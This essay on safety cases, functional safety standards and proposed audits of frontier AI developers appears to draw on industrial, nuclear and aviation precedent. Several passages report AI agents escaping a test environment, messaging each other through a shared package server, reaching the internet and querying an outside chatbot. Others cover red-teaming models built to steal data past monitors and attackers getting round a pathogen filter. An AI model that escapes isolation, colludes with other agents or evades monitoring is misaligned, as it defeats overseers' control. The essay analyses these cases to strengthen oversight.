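A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Suppose engineers claim that a bridge can safely carry 40-ton trucks for 50 years, and their evidence is that a 60-ton truck crossed it in June. They have to explain why a single crossing in June is evidence that the bridge will stay safe through 50 winters. An assessor would concentrate on that explanation.

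Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*). Engineers often draw them as diagrams, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and the evidence at the bottom. They should start the case when they start the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system.

A developer could write a small safety case for the part of the release review that covers whether mitigations are adequate. Suppose its new model, without safeguards, can help a biology graduate with some steps in making a pathogen, and the developer wants to sell access to it with a filter that blocks dangerous requests.

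| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assessor's challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling access for a year is acceptably safe as far as pathogens are concerned | The developer knows the routes to harm, has blocked them and will notice if a block fails | The four claims below | How much risk is acceptable, and who decided? |
| The developer knows how the model could help | Biologists listed the steps and tested which ones the model makes easier | Report by eight outside biologists | Did they consider a user who also has other AI tools? |
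| The filter stops dangerous requests | It reads every request, and the test requests resemble real ones | It blocked 98 percent of 2,000 test requests | What if someone tries 50 times? |
| Skilled attackers can't easily get around the filter | If paid experts struggle, other people will too | Experts spent 400 hours and found three ways around it, which the developer closed | Did anyone try variations on those three? |
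| The developer will notice misuse and stop it | Staff investigate suspicious accounts | In a drill, they closed an account within six hours | What could a user learn in six hours? |

The 98 percent figure applies to single requests. If each attempt is independent, the chance that the filter blocks all 50 is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36 percent, so almost two-thirds of attackers who try 50 times would get at least one answer.

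The developer might reply that it closes an account after the third blocked request. The chance that the filter blocks the first three is 0.98³, or 94 percent, so about 6 percent of attackers would get an answer before losing the account. But an attacker with ten accounts would have about a 45 percent chance of getting one. Without disputing any of the evidence, the assessor has found that the safety case depends on how hard it is to open ten accounts, which the developer had not listed as a safety measure.

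The challenge to the main claim is harder to answer. The developer could define acceptable risk as no more than the risk from models already on sale. That would give the assessor a baseline, but if every company used the same rule and each new model added a little risk, the total could rise with each release even if every safety case succeeded.

### Integrity levels and failure rates

Industrial engineers use a more numerical method for systems that act when something goes wrong, such as a valve that shuts off a pipe when the pressure gets too high. The method comes from the international standard IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Engineers assign each safety function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level corresponds to a band of failure rates, which Lundteigen sets out.

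| Level | Chance of failing when needed, for functions needed less than once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions needed more often or all the time |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously about once a year, and the owner will accept one accident in 200 years. The valve may then fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed, a probability of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band.

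Engineers can estimate whether a valve is that reliable. Let λ be the rate at which valves of this type fail without anyone noticing, and τ the time between tests. A failure happens on average halfway between two tests, so it stays hidden for about τ ÷ 2. The chance that the valve is broken when the plant needs it is therefore approximately

PFD = λ × τ ÷ 2

where PFD stands for probability of failure on demand. If λ is two failures per million hours and the owner tests the valve once a year (every 8,760 hours), the PFD is 0.0088, which is too high. Testing every six months brings it down to 0.0044. The valve is no more reliable than before, but a broken one stays in place for less time.

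This calculation needs a known value of λ and covers only the kinds of failure that engineers have data on. A design mistake can disable every valve of the same type at once, however often the owner tests them for wear. The standard deals with such mistakes by requiring more careful work at higher levels. For example, its rules for documenting each step of development become stricter from SIL 2 to SIL 4. A SIL therefore rests partly on measured failure rates and partly on the belief that careful work produces fewer mistakes. Feakins and colleagues mention long-standing reservations about SILs but would still like equivalent standards for frontier AI.

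Foundation models lack components with measured failure rates. A filter fails on particular inputs rather than wearing out like a valve, and its failure rate depends on who is writing the inputs. Testing it every month shortens the time a failure goes undetected only if the tests include inputs that trigger the failure.

The column that places a 2 percent failure rate in SIL 1 applies only to functions needed less than once a year, so it does not cover the filter that misses 2 percent of dangerous requests. If the filter receives 1,000 dangerous requests a day, it misses 20, or about 0.8 an hour, which is roughly 80,000 times the highest hourly rate in the SIL 1 band. Most of the 20 missed requests would probably lead to no harm, so the comparison is too harsh, but nobody has the data to say by how much.

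Lundteigen writes that the current (2010) edition of the standard does not permit AI. Engineers specify an AI system only indirectly, through its training data, and they can't review its code for faults as they would with ordinary software. They also can't easily understand the system or predict its behavior. A technical report published in 2024 identifies possible ways to use AI in safety functions, and standards bodies are developing the report into a formal standard.

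Engineers could still apply the method to conventional equipment around a model. For example, a switch that cuts a model off from the internet is ordinary hardware and software with a simple job, so its maker could specify it, test it and give it an integrity level. That level would cover whether the switch works when triggered, but not whether the monitor triggers it in time.

### How independent the assessor must be

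IEC 61508 also requires an independent review called a functional safety assessment. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), a US government guide to mine safety, defines it as an evidence-based judgment of the safety that a system has achieved. The assessor checks whether people follow the planned procedures and whether those procedures are suitable for achieving the safety objectives. An auditor who applied this definition to a release review would have to consider whether the review could catch a dangerous model.

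Lundteigen describes assessments in which one or two people prepare for a few days, then spend a day or two on site. They spot-check the main documents instead of reading everything, interview staff, and report each finding with the name of whoever must act on it. In the process industries, such as oil and chemicals, an assessment is compulsory before a safety system starts work and at intervals afterward, for example every five years. A developer that changes its safeguards 400 times a year would need assessments much more often.

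Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page from an equipment maker, includes a table showing that the required independence rises with the safety integrity level (SIL). For SIL 1, the assessor can be a colleague who did not work on that phase of the project. SIL 2 requires an independent person or, preferably in some cases, an independent department. SIL 3 requires at least an independent department, and SIL 4 an independent organization. The standard favors the more independent choice when the design is new or complex, or when the company has little experience with similar designs, all of which apply to a new frontier model.

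For some phases of a project, the assessor's required independence depends on the possible consequences instead of the SIL, and an independent organization is compulsory when very many people could die. The Illinois Act's requirement for an outside auditor fits this rule reasonably well, given the scale of the catastrophes the Act covers. Unlike SILs, which grade the safety function, the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose grade how much confidence an audit provides.

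But an "independent organization" need not be a separate company. Omron, another equipment maker, cites a note in IEC 61508 that allows an internal unit to qualify if it has the right skills and its management and resources are separate from the developers'. ABB adds that the process-industry version of the standard is less strict and doesn't link independence to the SIL. An AI company could therefore use an established standard to justify assessing itself. An auditor should ask who sets the internal unit's budget and who can dismiss its head.

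### How Britain examines a nuclear operator's case

Some regulators set goals and leave companies to work out how to meet them. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) works largely this way. The operator of a reactor writes the safety case and is responsible for it. The operator's own independent reviewers examine the case before ONR does. ONR's specialists then choose the parts that matter most to safety, question the operator about them and judge the answers against published principles. Some work, such as restarting a reactor after a planned shutdown, can't go ahead without ONR's consent.

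The main goal is to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator must take a further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Suppose an accident that would kill 100 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, and a precaution would prevent it entirely. The precaution would save an average of 0.01 lives a year. If the operator values each life at £2 million and treats costs as grossly disproportionate only above ten times the benefit, it should be willing to pay up to

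0.01 × £2,000,000 × 10 = £200,000 a year

ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014) also contain numerical targets. For someone living near a nuclear site, the risk of death from an accident there should be below 1 in 10,000 a year, and ideally below 1 in a million. Inspectors press for improvements when the risk is between these figures and generally stop pressing once it is below the lower one, although the operator's legal duty continues.

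British inspectors have changed a reactor's design by challenging its safety case. In 2009, while assessing the reactor later chosen for the Hinkley Point C power station, they objected that the computers that ran it were too closely connected to those that would shut it down in an emergency. A single fault might have disabled both. The designers added a backup shutdown system that didn't use computers. The burden of proof was on the designers, so the inspectors could object without proving that the computers would fail together.

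This burden of proof could be easier to apply to AI than the formula. If experts' estimates of the yearly chance that a model contributes to 100 deaths range from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, the spending that the formula would justify on a precaution ranges from £20 million to £2,000. An Illinois auditor also lacks ONR's power to withhold consent.

### Nimrod and the 737 MAX

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that leaked fuel had most likely reached a hot-air pipe. The fire risk dated from design changes made decades earlier. The safety case that BAE Systems completed for the Nimrod the year before the accident should have identified the danger.

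Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they set out to document its safety instead of looking for dangers. BAE left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", and did not make this clear when it presented the work as finished. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the case without properly checking BAE's work.

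A compliance audit could have confirmed that BAE had delivered the safety case and that an independent adviser had approved it, but an auditor who counted the open hazards would have quickly found the problem. The Nimrod's long flight record is also similar to the record an AI developer cites when it argues that its earlier models caused no catastrophes.

Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to push the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings led to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 that killed 346 people.

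The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the plane's horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees instead of 0.6, but did not properly update the safety assessment it had given the FAA. Boeing also assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within seconds, and rated the danger as less than catastrophic, which reduced the analysis it had to do. A panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

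A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA had known of problems and not passed them on. In a 2016 survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. These employees had the technical knowledge but depended on Boeing for their careers. The Nimrod's adviser worked for a separate company and failed because it didn't do the checking. An auditor of a foundation model needs independence and enough time to examine the work. The MCAS case is also a reason to ask for a list of every change the developer made to a model or its safeguards after the risk assessment.

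### Safety cases for AI models

The UK AI Security Institute set out a research agenda on safety cases in 2024, and its researchers have published outlines for developers to adapt. Goemans and colleagues (2024) wrote one for the claim that a model is not capable enough to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways an attacker might use the model, designs a test task to represent each one, and argues that a model that fails the tasks couldn't carry out the attacks. The argument doesn't hold if the tasks are harder than real attacks, or if the testers didn't get the model's best performance.

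Korbak and colleagues (2025) sketched a safety case for the claim that an AI agent working inside a company won't succeed in stealing sensitive data, even if it tries. A team builds versions of the model designed to steal data and checks whether the company's monitoring catches them. The developer must then argue that the team made the model as good at stealing as it could be, and that the monitoring works at least as well in real use as in the test. An assessor could challenge both points by asking a second team to try to get data past the monitoring.

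Feakins and colleagues criticize this kind of work for concentrating on the finished model. AI researchers tend to argue that a model is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong, whereas aircraft engineers argue that an engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and use tests only to support that argument. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to begin before training, with choices such as which biology texts to leave out of the data. They also object that one of the institute's outlines gives evidence for a claim that new kinds of cyberattack pose no risk, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

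The criticism of relying on testing alone is sound, but AI developers do so partly because they have little other evidence. They can't simply copy aircraft engineers, who can explain why a thicker turbine blade is stronger. Nobody can yet say with the same confidence how leaving a set of texts out of the training data will affect a model's abilities.

OpenAI began to adopt safety cases in autumn 2026, after one of its models broke out of a test environment in July and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and accepted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. According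 to IT之家's Chinese news article *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI wants several senior managers, such as a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review each case, and any of them should be able to veto the training. Responsibility for the safety case should also count in the performance reviews of the managers who run the training.

Giving each reviewer a veto is a strong control, because one doubtful manager can stop a run. By the standards of IEC 61508, though, the reviewers are not very independent. The research vice president may be responsible for the work under review, and all three work for a company that wants the model. In November, OpenAI also announced a pilot in which four outside organizations, including the evaluation group METR, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

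OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't think it can yet depend on a model's alignment to prevent harm.

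OpenAI claims that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An assessor would compare this with an incident on September 20, when an agent in training used a gap in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but that it took two and a half hours to stop the job. The 35 seconds start only at the order to halt, so they would not include most of that delay. OpenAI's systems now stop a job automatically when they detect that a model has reached the internet. The assessor should test this by planting a harmless breach and measuring the time from the breach until the job stops.

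The July incident shows how writing out a safety argument could help. OpenAI meant to keep its agents separate from each other and from the internet, but they could all write files to the same internal service for software packages. They used it to exchange messages and to reach the internet. In a safety case, "the agents can't communicate" and "the agents can't get online" would have been separate claims that depended on the same server. An assessor who traced each claim to its evidence would have had a good chance of noticing this shared dependence, although it is much easier to see afterward.

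### Whether anyone can weigh the evidence

The main objection to auditing a safety case is that nobody knows how strongly the evidence supports the claim that a system is safe. An auditor can confirm that experts spent 400 hours attacking a filter. But there is no record of how often filters that withstood 400 hours of attacks failed in the following year, so the auditor can't say whether 400 hours is enough. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has also argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence.

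Assigning probabilities to the claims doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure of each of the four supporting claims in the pathogen case, and the main claim needs all four. The assessor should then be 66 percent (0.9⁴) sure of the main claim if the doubts are independent, 60 percent if no two claims would fail together, and 90 percent if all four would fail together. The assessor usually doesn't know which applies. Multiplying also penalizes thoroughness, since a developer that lists ten necessary claims at 90 percent each gets 35 percent, while one that leaves out six of them gets 66 percent. Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed proposed techniques for calculating confidence in such arguments and showed that they could give implausible results.

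Defenders of safety cases reply that a safety case at least shows which parts of the argument are uncertain. In the pathogen case, the assessor started with the filter's 98 percent success rate and ended up asking how many accounts one person could open, which the developer can measure and limit. Without the written argument, a committee might have seen only the 98 percent figure. Feakins and colleagues also deny that developers must choose between evidence and argument, because engineers should collect evidence about risks throughout development and use the safety case to organize it.

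This reply works only if someone looks for the doubt. The Nimrod's safety case listed its open hazards, but the people who approved it did not act on them. A neat diagram can also make a weak argument look stronger. An auditor should therefore be suspicious of a safety case that contains no unanswered challenges.

The objection does rule out some conclusions. An auditor can't give reasonable assurance that a filter will withstand every attacker for a year, and should decline to give an opinion on that claim. But the auditor can still check whether the evidence is genuine, whether each claim is supported by an argument, whether two safeguards depend on the same component, and whether the developer answered the assessor's challenges. The auditor can find that a case has failed on any of these points, even when no check can establish that the model is safe.

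A developer could make these checks part of an ordinary compliance audit by committing to a safety case in its frontier AI framework. The framework might require a written case before each release that lists every unresolved challenge and names the executive who accepted the risk. An auditor could then report a missing name as a deviation without deciding how dangerous the model was.

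## Proposed ways to audit AI developers and who should do it

Since 2025, researchers have published several plans for auditing AI developers by combining accountants' tests of controls with technical tests of models. The plans differ mainly in how much the auditor sees and how long the auditor stays. Lawmakers in Illinois and California have begun to decide who may conduct the audits.

### Four levels of assurance

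Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much a reader can rely on them. The lowest of their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) involves a few weeks' work on one AI system, and the highest involves permanent monitoring that should be reliable even if the company is determined to deceive.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Access | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
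| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, records of decisions and computing use, interviews across departments | Sloppy work, selective reporting of test results, broken rules in the areas examined | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The inner workings of every model; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Collusion among several parties; tampering with the monitoring itself |
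| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice, several independently chosen audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the highest level anyone had achieved and expected AAL-2 to become possible by mid-year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 still needed research. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

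An auditor at AAL-1 takes most of the company's statements at face value. If the company says that its safety committee reviewed a new model on March 3, the auditor might read the minutes and interview the chair. An AAL-2 auditor would also repeat some of the tests the committee relied on and ask staff in other departments how the company really made the decision. The AAL-2 auditor could then report that the company followed its release rule for the model.

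The Illinois audit seems to need something close to AAL-2. AAL-1 concentrates on a single system, while an Illinois auditor has to cover all of a developer's frontier models and assess its internal controls in detail. AAL-1 also relies too heavily on the company's word to support reasonable assurance. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, the smallest the audit duty covers. But AAL-2 auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so their clean report would be weak evidence if the company had hidden a model.

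Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate finding about one part can give a false picture of the rest. They call this an abstraction error. For example, an auditor might confirm that the company's review committee thoroughly reviewed its main chatbot, while engineers were using an unreleased version with much wider permissions that nobody had reviewed. The committee might also approve a model with a strict filter that the product team relaxes a month later. Gomez and colleagues suggest checking cryptographically that the model on sale is the one the safety team tested. This would expose a swapped model but not necessarily a weaker filter, so the auditor would also need the filter's settings.

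### Fixing the questions and pass marks in advance

In Brundage and colleagues' standard workflow, the auditor agrees on the scope, arranges access, gathers evidence, then analyzes and verifies it. After reporting, the auditor watches for changes that would make the findings outdated. The company can correct factual errors in the draft, but its comments go on record. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against it.

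Auditors already need to set their materiality rules and sample sizes before examining the files. Brundage and colleagues propose that they also set the questions, measurements and pass marks in advance, a practice scientists call preregistration.

If a developer released nine models in a year, an audit plan for the release-review duty might require all nine releases to pass checks such as whether the committee finished its review before the release decision.

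The developer could see these questions without much harm once the audited year was over, because it could no longer change what had happened. Tests of the model need more secrecy, since a developer that knew the prompts could train the model to pass. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to keep the auditor's test material or train on it. Auditors could also add "canary" data, distinctive text that might later show whether the company had broken its promise.

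They also want auditors who find something unexpected to be free to widen the audit, which conflicts somewhat with preregistration. An auditor could preregister the planned tests and report any added ones separately.

Preregistration does not help an auditor choose the right pass mark. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI.

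### Turning a company's promises into checks

Auditors can work around the lack of common criteria by starting from what the company has promised. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an outsider check whether a company follows its own safety framework, and leaves whether the framework is good enough to a separate review. When the paper was written, 12 companies had published frameworks, and two of them, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42, had committed to commissioning compliance reviews.

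The reviewer could grade each promise as the company wrote it. This is cheap and easy for the public to follow, but it leaves a lot to interpretation. For more precision, the reviewer could break each promise into controls and test a random selection of them. In Homewood and colleagues' example, a company promises to keep its safety case accurate after it releases a model. The controls include two named employees who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of possible threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer marks each one as implemented or not.

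They also describe scoring the maturity of a company's processes from 1 (improvised) to 5 (among the best anywhere), often with a target of 3. Such scores would suit the Illinois audit poorly because they describe how a company usually works. A company with a consistent, well-documented release process could reach its target even in a year when executives released the most capable model without a review.

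Testing controls fits better. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the company, or a professional services firm it hires, write the controls. But the company might choose controls it already meets, and the hired firm would be judging its own work if it later did the audit. The auditor should therefore compare the controls with the framework before testing them, and report any promise in the framework that no control covers.

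The reviewer also has to decide which evidence to examine. Organization charts and board minutes are easy to provide, but they mostly show how the company intends to work. Approval emails can show whether staff followed the procedure, and interviews can reveal unwritten habits. System logs and the model provide the strongest evidence, but giving the reviewer access to them carries the greatest security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

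Employees may tell a reviewer less than they know because they fear retaliation or expect to profit from a launch. A company may also worry that a record of known but unaddressed dangers would help someone sue it for negligence. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and strong whistleblower protections.

They outline three versions of the review. In the minimalist version, an accounting firm reads only high-level documents, and the company announces that a review took place but delays nothing because of the findings. In the comprehensive version, accountants and technical experts use every kind of source, and the company publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas. Illinois requires publication of the redacted report itself, which is more than the comprehensive version requires, but, as in the minimalist version, releases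 can continue whatever the auditor finds.

### Using the work of internal auditors

Many large companies have internal auditors, who check the company's controls and report to its board instead of to the managers they examine. The White House accord calls for such a team at AI developers, and Gomez and colleagues explain how developers could set one up. They think the best compromise is a chief auditor inside the company who brings in outside specialists. The company can then restrict its most sensitive material to its own staff.

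Internal auditors can act quickly. Gomez and colleagues describe rapid reviews that take six to eight weeks, which an internal audit team could start if managers released a model without the required safety approval. An outside auditor who visits once a year might not hear about the release for months.

Several of their suggested tests would suit the release-review duty. Auditors could look for a case where the framework stopped or changed a release. A committee that has approved every model without conditions may have had nothing to object to, or may not have examined the models seriously. Auditors could also search the minutes for releases that went ahead despite an unresolved objection, and compare each decision with the numerical risk limits the company had set.

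Good paperwork can mislead internal auditors too. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, an American credit agency that had documented procedures for handling incidents but failed to patch known weaknesses, which attackers exploited in 2017. An internal team that audited only the release committee could miss a similar failure in the filters the committee had approved.

Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance by itself. They are right, but an outside auditor can still use the internal team's work. Financial auditors often do this after repeating some of the internal auditors' tests and checking that those auditors are competent and objective.

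Internal auditors would save the outside auditor little time on nine release files, but more on a larger job, such as checking 400 changes to safeguards. If the internal auditors had checked each change as it happened, the outside auditor could recheck a random sample and stop relying on their other checks if any result differed. This could save a lot of time, since in Gomez and colleagues' illustrative plan, auditing the tests for dangerous cyber abilities takes 100 days and auditing the safety filters takes another 100.

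### One faulty release review under each proposal

Suppose a developer's framework promises that a committee will review all safety test results before each release. Before one release, the committee meets on time but receives a summary that omits a failed biology test. One member notices the omission and objects by message, but the release goes ahead.

| Proposal | What the auditor would examine | Likely result |
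|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 audit | Minutes, interviews with key staff, the auditor's own tests of the model | Might discover the dangerous ability, but probably not the missing result or the objection |
| AAL-2 audit | Decision records, test logs, interviews across departments, a repeat of some tests | Would probably find the missing result, and might hear about the objection |
| Minimalist compliance review | The framework, organization charts and board minutes | Would probably report compliance, because the meeting took place |
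| Comprehensive compliance review | The same documents, plus messages, logs, interviews and tests of controls | Would probably find both and report a broken promise |
| Internal audit | Potentially any company record, soon after the release | Could find both within weeks, but might tell only management and the board |

If the promise in the framework had been vaguer, even the comprehensive compliance review might have had to conclude that the company complied. An AAL-2 auditor could still have criticized the company, because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge developers against industry best practices as well as the developers' own policies.

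### Who may sign an Illinois audit

Illinois does not require auditors to hold a license or belong to a profession. Its competence rule is so loosely worded that an accounting firm could argue that it qualifies because it once hired a frontier safety expert as a subcontractor. The Act doesn't require any state body to approve auditors in advance, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is competent.

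The independence rules also leave gaps. The Act forbids a "financial interest" but does not define the term. The ban clearly prevents an audit firm from owning shares in the developer. It may not cover shares owned by an individual auditor, because the "third party" that the Act restricts is normally the firm. Individual auditors must disclose such conflicts, but the Act does not expressly disqualify them.

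The Act also does not expressly stop a firm from earning $1 million for an audit and $5 million for advising the same developer. Accountants would have to follow their profession's independence rules, but AI evaluators have no equivalent licensing body.

Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules, under which lead auditors would hold no shares directly in the company and everyone else on the team would disclose any they have. Audit firms would keep audits strictly separate from consulting, and people would wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. These rules could exclude many of the few people with the right skills, so Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees of AI companies work on narrow technical parts of an audit. They accept that a lead auditor could then become a front for a subcontractor who does the real work.

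Audit firms should also avoid depending on one client. In other industries, a single client can typically provide no more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees. A firm that audited only frontier developers and charged them all the same would need at least seven clients to stay below 15 percent and eleven to stay below 10, but only six companies signed the White House accord. A large accounting firm would meet either limit easily, but it is more likely to sell the developer other services. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

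### California's two laws on auditors

Governor Newsom signed both California laws on September 9, 2026. Neither requires a developer to hire an auditor.

SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations" that have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. By January 1, 2028, the agency must set the application requirements, the criteria for designation, and the procedures for suspending or removing an organization. Applicants must describe their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law sets no date for the first designation, so the first Illinois auditors may have to start before California has designated anyone.

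Under the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" from January 1, 2029, must first register with the same agency. Applicants list their certifications and describe their procedures and the standards they use. The law does not provide for a competence test, and the agency must state that registration isn't an endorsement.

Registered auditors will have to follow rules that would fill several of the gaps in the Illinois Act. They may not evaluate work that they designed or carried out themselves. They may not negotiate for a job with the developer while working on the audit, or assign to the audit anyone who was responsible for its subject matter at the developer in the past 12 months. They must identify in their reports anything within the scope that they did not assess, and any material gaps in their evidence or access. They must keep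 the supporting documents for at least ten years.

Legislators weakened a rule that would have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final version allows auditors to seek a job with the developer from the day after the audit ends.

Licensed accountants satisfy the rules on independence and reports if they follow their profession's standards. The state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them, while the agency investigates complaints against other auditors and can remove those auditors from the registry.

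These rules will come a year too late for the first Illinois audits.

Whether AB 1405 will apply to later Illinois audits is unclear. It covers audits of controls "necessary for compliance with state law". In a California statute this probably means California law, and auditors must list the California laws under which they work. But a developer will probably use one framework for both states. An auditor who checked it for Illinois would be examining controls that California law also requires, so a cautious auditor would register. An earlier version, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have covered only audits required by a state statute. That wording would have given Illinois auditors a better argument for not registering, because California's frontier AI law does not require audits.

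### Accounting firms and specialist evaluators

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm that could review a developer. They rate the four largest accounting firms high on risk management, compliance reviews, reputation and handling sensitive information, but low on AI expertise. They rate specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research high on AI expertise and reputation, but low on compliance reviews because these groups had never done one. The ratings are the researchers' own 2025 judgments and may already be somewhat out of date, but the two kinds of firm do differ in training.

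An accountant would know to check the release log for missing entries but might accept the results of a virology test that used poor prompts. An evaluator would probably notice the poor prompts but might not think to question the log.

Evaluators also have a conflict of interest that accountants mostly avoid, because developers already hire them to test models before release. An evaluator who later audited the release review might have to judge whether its own test was good enough. AB 1405 forbids this. The Illinois Act requires each framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks, but it doesn't directly address the conflict. Because few groups can test for dangerous biological knowledge or deception, a developer could hire most of them as testers and leave hardly anyone suitable to audit it.

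Homewood and colleagues recommend a joint team of a large accounting firm and an evaluator for their middle version of the review. The accounting firm could hire the evaluator as a subcontractor, or the developer could hire both. If the developer hires both, each firm can more easily blame the other for a mistake. The accounting firms also may not want the work, since the market may be too small to justify the risk to their reputations.

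On a joint team, the lead auditor who signs the Illinois report takes responsibility for some work outside their own field. A lead auditor from an accounting firm should at least be able to explain why the biologists considered a test adequate and what would have changed their minds, because otherwise the lead auditor's signature adds little to the biologists' own.

### Whether the standards and auditors exist

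The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. Citizen Portal, a site that covers government meetings, reports that the Chamber's witness, Laura Bennett, called the bill "premature" because no objective standards existed for judging AI auditors. Bennett warned that a registry without such standards would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality". The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, told the same committee that businesses could not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could create similar confidence in AI.

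AI auditors lack the detailed standards that accountants have, which weakens the comparison with financial statements. Research on AI auditing largely supports the Chamber's description of the field. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* and found 58 about audits that examine how an AI model works with other components, its users or other systems. Of these, 38 (65.5 percent) proposed or outlined a method instead of applying an existing one. Fewer than half used the term "auditor", often without explaining what position or qualifications the auditor should have.

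Davis and colleagues searched the databases in November 2024 and left out audits of a model alone, so their figures don't describe all AI auditing today. Healthcare was the most common application, and general-purpose, generative and multimodal systems together made up only 29.3 percent of the collection. An auditor of a frontier developer would therefore find few tested methods in it.

Older surveys found similar problems, mostly among people who audited automated decisions for bias and other harms. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people in the field and interviewed ten industry leaders. They recommended clear standards and a formal way to evaluate auditors, possibly with accreditation. Ojewale and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 practitioners and found that they had many tools for evaluating AI systems but too little help with other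 parts of an audit, such as discovering harms. These studies are useful as history, but they did not examine compulsory audits of frontier developers.

The lack of standards is a good reason to give auditors time to prepare, but a weaker reason to have no audits, because auditors improve their methods partly by using them. The final version of AB 1405 starts in 2029 instead of 2027, which partly meets the Chamber's objection. An earlier version of SB 813 might have met it more directly. Under that version, according to another analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a state agency would have published an "advanced safety standard" for AI systems and models that substantially exceeded minimum requirements. The final law concentrates on criteria for the organizations that assess AI systems and models.

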